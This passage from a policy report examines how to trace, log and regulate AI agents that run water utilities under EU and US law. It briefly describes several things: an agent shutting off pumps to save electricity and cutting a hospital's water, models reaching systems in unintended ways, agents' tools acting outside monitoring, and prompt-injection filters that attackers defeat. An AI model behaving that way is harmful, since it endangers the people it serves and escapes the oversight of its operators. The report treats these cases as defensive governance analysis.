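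The utility should also compare two lists of what the agent started, the staff's and the exercise team's, because a fast response that misses one of three items has not contained the incident. The utility should repeat the exercise at night and with the duty manager out of reach, and plan around the slowest result, since a few exercises cannot show how bad a response might get.

### Finding out who caused an action

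Suppose a pump vendor's agent reports worn seals, the utility's planning agent asks its purchasing agent for replacements, and the supplier's agent accepts an order for 5,000 seals instead of 50. The vendor's agent may have sent the wrong number, the planning agent may have misread it, or an attacker may have changed it on the way. Each company's log records only a valid request from the previous agent.

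Current standards make it harder to trace an instruction to its source. Lotfi, Karim and colleagues point out that under the Agent2Agent protocol, messages about a task share an identifier that has no owner. Any authenticated program that obtains the identifier can join the conversation, read its history and influence later tasks. A log entry that records only this identifier therefore does not show who wrote the instruction.

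The name on a change can also be false. The Trivy attacker copied the original authors' names, email addresses and dates onto the malicious changes. The forgery was exposed because the changes lacked GitHub's cryptographic signature, and some that were dated 2021 or 2022 built on code from March 2026.

A usable record lets investigators connect logs from several organisations and check each entry without trusting the agent. The table lists what each entry should contain.

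| What to record | What it shows in the seal order |
|---|---|
| One task number that every company's log uses | Which entries in the four agents' logs belong together |
| The person or organisation that started the task, and a signed record of each delegation | Who authorised the purchase, and whether each agent was allowed to pass it on |
| The agent's identity and the versions of its model, instructions and tools | Whether an update came just before the mistake |
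| The data the agent read, where it came from and a fingerprint of it | Whether the number was already 5,000 when it arrived |
| The exact request, the credential's identifier and the receiving system's reply | What the supplier really accepted |
| Any approval, with what the approver saw | Whether a person agreed to 5,000 seals or only to "replacement seals" |
| The time, from synchronised clocks | Which change came first |

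The record should identify a credential without containing it, because anyone who can read a token in a log can use it.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that agents could become easier to audit than the people they replace, since software can record every step in a structured form, though they acknowledge that such records are neither standardised nor mandatory and that they raise costs and privacy concerns. Such recording is possible for requests and replies, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note that agents' logs are often huge and repetitive, and that tools may act outside the operator's monitoring. A log of the model's reasoning may help investigators decide where to look, but the systems that received its requests provide better evidence of what happened.

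The utility cannot read the vendor's logs, so its contract should require the vendor to keep these records and hand them over within a fixed time. The agencies recommend investigating with CAST (Causal Analysis using System Theory), a companion to STPA for finding causes across the whole system. Investigators might find that the vendor's agent sent the wrong number, the planning agent had no check for implausible quantities and the purchasing system had no limit. All three faults need fixing, regardless of who pays for the seals. The agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability in their policies, and the companies should agree on it before they connect their agents.

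## What official guidance, standards and law require

Operators can choose whether to adopt most of the measures described so far, but the law already requires some of them. A technical standard usually binds a company only if a law or contract refers to it. Voluntary guidance is not binding by itself, but a buyer can write it into a contract, and a regulator or court may consult it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

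A law's effect also depends on which company it binds. An agent that runs a water utility's pumps involves at least three: the developer of the model, the vendor that builds the agent around it, and the utility that connects it to the pumps. A law that requires the developer to publish a safety plan does not require the utility to limit the agent's credentials.

The table lists the main binding rules in the European Union and the United States. None has a separate category for AI agents, so they cover agents only through general terms such as "AI system" or "product with digital elements".

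| Law | Who has the duties | Evidence it demands | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider (usually the vendor) and deployer (the operator) | Risk management, technical file, logs, conformity assessment | 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developer | Documentation; for the most capable models, also tests and incident reports | 2 August 2025 for new models |
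| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer of a digital product | Reports of attacks; later also a risk assessment and component list | Reports since 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Medium-sized and large operators in listed sectors | Security measures, incident reports | National laws were due by October 2024 |
| US electricity reliability rules (NERC CIP) | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | Records of access, changes and suppliers; incident reports | In force, with later dates for some new parts |
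| America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 | Water systems that serve more than 3,300 people | Certificate that a risk assessment and an emergency plan exist | In force, renewed every five years |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Published safety framework, incident reports | 1 January 2026 |

### When the EU's AI Act counts an agent as high-risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. In critical infrastructure, a system is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in the listed sectors is high-risk. For example, an agent that answers letters about water bills is not high-risk.

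Under the Act, a system is a safety component if it is meant to perform a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people's health or safety, or property. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 count software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance as a safety component, even if the provider calls it an efficiency tool. The reason is that a fault could cause a fire or explosion, or produce carbon monoxide. The example concerns AI in products, but the Act has only one definition of a safety component. The same reasoning should therefore extend to an agent that saves electricity by rescheduling pumps, if a bad schedule could leave a hospital without water.

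One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, supports the opposite reading. It describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples include systems that monitor water pressure. An agent that schedules pumps helps to run the service, so a vendor could argue that this description excludes it. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, which weakens the argument. Nobody has tested it in court, because the duties have not started.

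Classification also depends on the intended purpose, which authorities determine from the provider's manuals, contracts and advertising. According to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, authorities will probably use the guidelines as a benchmark, although they are not binding. If a utility gives a general-purpose office agent a new purpose that makes it high-risk, such as running pumps, the utility becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

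A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* summarises the four grounds, any one of which is enough: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves completed human work, detects patterns in decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work. An agent that drafts a pump schedule for an engineer to check might qualify, but one that starts and stops the pumps itself hardly could.

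### What the AI Act will require, and from when

An amendment known as the AI Omnibus moved the start of the duties for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. For AI in regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the delay should give officials time to finish the guidelines and technical standards. Authorities will presume that a provider who follows an officially recognised standard meets the duties it covers.

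Once the duties start, the provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of its data, and design the system to log events and let a person oversee and stop it. The provider must also show that the system is accurate, robust and secure, register it, and keep a technical file. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must report the disruption within two days of learning of it.

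The utility, as the deployer, has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If it finds a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act exempts critical infrastructure from the fundamental rights assessment that public bodies often have to complete before using other kinds of high-risk AI.

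The Act lets the provider of a critical infrastructure system carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body. The resulting file could therefore be the provider's own argument that its product is safe. A utility that wants someone independent to try to refute that argument has to arrange this itself.

Systems already on the market may also avoid the new duties for years. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for them, and the Act applies its high-risk rules to them only if their design changes significantly after the start date. The original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities use. A vendor that starts selling an AI agent to control pumps in November 2027 could therefore face fewer duties than a competitor that starts a month later.

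Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties to document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties barely address how a vendor should connect a model to physical equipment such as a pump.

### Duties on suppliers and operators under EU cybersecurity law

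The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. They must also send a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning of the problem. These duties apply even to products that were on the market before that date.

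From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also design new products securely, keep a software bill of materials and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act covers a vendor's cloud service if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. It might therefore cover an agent in the cloud that controls a device in the pumping station, but not an agent that the vendor offers purely as an online service.

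NIS2 applies to operators in sectors such as energy, transport, health, drinking water and waste water, generally those with at least 50 staff or more than 10 million euros in turnover and assets. It is a directive, so each EU country implements it through its own law, and many missed the October 2024 deadline.

NIS2 requires the operators it covers to take security measures that suit their risks, including access control, incident handling, backups and checks on direct suppliers. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be liable for failures. Operators must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, send a fuller notification within 72 hours and submit a final report within a month of that notification.

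NIS2 does not specifically mention prompt injection or agents' credentials, but its general requirements already cover much of the advice on securing agents. For example, a utility that gave an agent a password to every system would struggle to show that its access control was suitable. But these requirements are so broad that two inspectors could reasonably disagree about whether an agent controlling a pump needs an independent level sensor.

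### Electricity, water and frontier developers in the United States

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory rules for the high-voltage grid, and a federal regulator approves them. Its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards require operators of the more important control systems to restrict remote access, authorise changes and be able to cut off a vendor's connection. They must also have a plan for supplier risks and report certain cyber incidents within an hour of identifying them.

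These rules would apply to an agent through the computers and connections it uses, but they fit it imperfectly. For example, anyone with access to the more important systems needs a background check at least every seven years, which makes no sense for software. Operators must also record which software is on a regulated computer, but if the agent's model runs in a vendor's cloud, the vendor could replace the model without changing anything on that computer.

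NERC's rules do not cover water systems. Under the 2018 water law, a utility must assess risks to its automated systems, prepare an emergency plan, and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it has done both. The law does not require the utility to test an agent before connecting it. A 2022 law will require critical infrastructure operators to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours once CISA's final rule takes effect.

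State laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53 and Illinois SB 315, mostly address model developers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 instead requires a risk management policy for some AI systems that control critical infrastructure, although the operator may write it after deployment.

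### NIST's unfinished standards for agents

Federal agencies must use SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. NIST cannot order private utilities to adopt its publications, but companies often follow the catalogue under contract. NIST is preparing overlays, which select and adapt these controls for particular uses. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists one overlay for single agents and one for groups of agents.

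NIST has not finished its security overlay for AI agents. Its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) places the volume on agents last of five and schedules the series for completion in 2027, depending on resources. On 20 October 2026, the project's page listed a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, but no draft for agents. Operators therefore cannot yet buy a product that meets NIST's agent overlay.

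The work on agent identity is further along. In February 2026, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, whose aims include research on agents' security and identity (CDO Magazine, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption*, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten tenets in October 2026. According to Biometric Update, more than 600 responses to the earlier concept paper shaped them. NIST accepts that current standards and technology do not fully satisfy all ten, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide.

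NIST also plans to revise its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a possible two-part guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents and the other on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The second part would help an operator whose agent empties a tank by mistake, because an incident team might otherwise think the event is not its responsibility.

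CISA and its partners say that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT rather than operational technology. They refer operators to documents from ETSI, a European standards body, on baseline security for AI and on securing AI's data supply chain, but advise them to check whether these suit their plants. Engineers can still use older standards such as IEC 61508 for the safety function.

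### The standing of the voluntary documents

Several national agencies put their names to the principles for AI in operational technology of December 2025 and the guidance on agents of May 2026, but neither document is law in any of those countries. Both contain recommendations and set no penalties or compliance dates. The May document states that it is not legal advice and disclaims liability for losses. There is no official test of compliance with either document, so a vendor that calls its product "compliant" has not passed one.

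| Document | Audience | Evidence it recommends | How it covers agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational technology principles, December 2025 | Infrastructure operators | Inventory of AI components, test results, logs of AI decisions | By name, alongside other AI |
| Guidance on agents, May 2026 | Organisations that build or use agents | Risk assessments, attack tests, logs | As its main subject |
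| US incident practices, October 2026 | Mainly organisations that train or test agents | Drills, tests of monitors, incident records | As their main subject |
| NIST identity tenets, October 2026 | Companies and consumer services | Record of actions that the agent cannot alter | As their main subject |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The companies that signed it | Reports from internal teams and outside evaluators | Through unintended access by models |

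The US incident practices call for organisations to meet any existing duty to report to CISA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that the practices also call for voluntary reports on control incidents and near misses. Because the practices are voluntary, they give an outside company damaged by an agent no right to see the developer's logs.

President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies agreed to control their models' behaviour, make an internal team responsible for checking the controls, hire an outside evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. They also agreed to ensure that their models do not access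 other systems in unintended ways.

That last promise addresses the kind of incident that hit Hugging Face, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no common auditor or testing method. Each of the six companies could therefore use a different test. The accord also does not cover utilities that give agents too many permissions.

### One pump agent in Belgium and California

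Suppose a vendor sells the same agent to two water companies, one in Belgium and one in California, each with 120 staff and serving 80,000 people. The agent runs in the vendor's cloud, uses another company's model and sends pump schedules to a controller at the waterworks. On an unusually hot day in December 2026, the vendor switches to a new model, and the agent turns off the pumps for six hours to save electricity. A hospital loses its water supply, although nobody has attacked the system.

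The Belgian company probably has to report the outage under the national law that implements NIS2. The directive's definition of an incident includes events that make a service unavailable, even if no attacker caused them. Inspectors could also ask how the company assessed the vendor and why no safeguard outside the agent kept water in the tank. The vendor probably has no reporting duty under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the agent made a bad decision and nothing compromised the product's security.

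The AI Act's high-risk duties would not yet apply. If the same thing happened in 2028, the vendor would have to defend its decision about whether the agent was a safety component. An independent control that always kept enough water in the tank could help the vendor argue that the agent was not one, since a failure of the agent would then be much less dangerous. The vendor might also avoid the duties through the grace period, unless the change of model counted as a significant design change.

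In California, the water company should have considered its automated systems in its last risk assessment, but federal law did not require it to get approval for the agent. Even when the CISA reporting duty applies, it might not cover this outage, because the underlying definition of an incident refers to harm "without lawful authority" and the agent had permission to control the pumps. SB 53 would probably not apply either, because the outage falls far below its threshold for catastrophe and the developer did not choose the schedule. Ordinary drinking-water law applies in both places whether or not an agent controls the pumps.

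| Question | Belgium | California |
|---|---|---|
| Must someone test the agent before it controls pumps? | The company has a general duty to manage risks; the vendor must test a high-risk system from December 2027 | No specific duty in the laws above |
| Must the company report an outage that the agent causes by mistake? | Probably, if it is significant | Not clearly, under federal cyber law |
| Must it report a dangerous command that the control box blocks? | Usually not | Usually not |
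| Does a new model need a fresh assessment? | Possibly, if the agent is high-risk | Only if the contract requires it |
| Is there a legal limit on the time it takes to stop the agent? | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

The two companies can close some of these gaps by contract, for example by requiring notice and a new test before any change of model. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 called for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A small water company may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, which is one reason to put them in law.

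### Whether minimum requirements should be mandatory

In HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*, Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, argues that the United States should mandate minimum security requirements for agents in critical infrastructure. She proposes protection against prompt injection, a documented way for people to override important decisions, logs of every autonomous action, and isolation that limits the damage from a compromised agent. Operators in the most critical sectors would also have to assess how likely a compromise is and how much harm it would do.

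She mainly argues that companies are deploying agents faster than governments can develop rules, and that attackers now move too fast for human defenders. She cites a report by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, which found that attackers took less than 30 minutes on average to start spreading through a network in 2025. Booz Allen sells cyber defences, and the figure covers attacks on networks in general, so it does not measure how often agents fail in infrastructure. A stronger reason for mandatory rules is that people who lose their water cannot choose a more careful supplier.

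The case for voluntary guidance is that nobody yet knows how to write some of these requirements well. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agents' security "nearly impossible". A vendor could therefore satisfy a rule requiring "protection against prompt injection" by installing a filter that a persistent attacker will defeat. A mandatory approval button could lead to careless approvals like those in Anthropic's test. The EU has already had to postpone duties because the standards behind them were not ready.

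This objection applies much less to logging and isolation. An inspector can use the agent's credentials to try to delete a log or send a forbidden command to a PLC, and check whether the system blocks the attempt. The inspector can also watch staff switch the agent off and run the pumps by hand. These tests work whatever model the agent uses, so lawmakers can require them without waiting for better model evaluations. A law can also impose general security duties without a standard for agents, as NIS2 does.

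Mandatory rules would cost small utilities money and require inspectors who understand both water and software. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by exempting agents that can only give advice, but the rules would then not address the risk of staff following bad advice. For an agent that controls pumps, it seems reasonable to require logs, isolation and a rehearsed manual takeover now, and to leave resistance to prompt injection to guidance until better tests exist.

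Ewbank believes the government could make these changes under its existing authority, but what happened in the water sector is a reason to doubt this. In March 2023, the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Several states and water industry groups sued, a court suspended the policy, and the EPA withdrew it that October. Mandatory rules for agents in American waterworks may therefore need a new law from Congress or the states.
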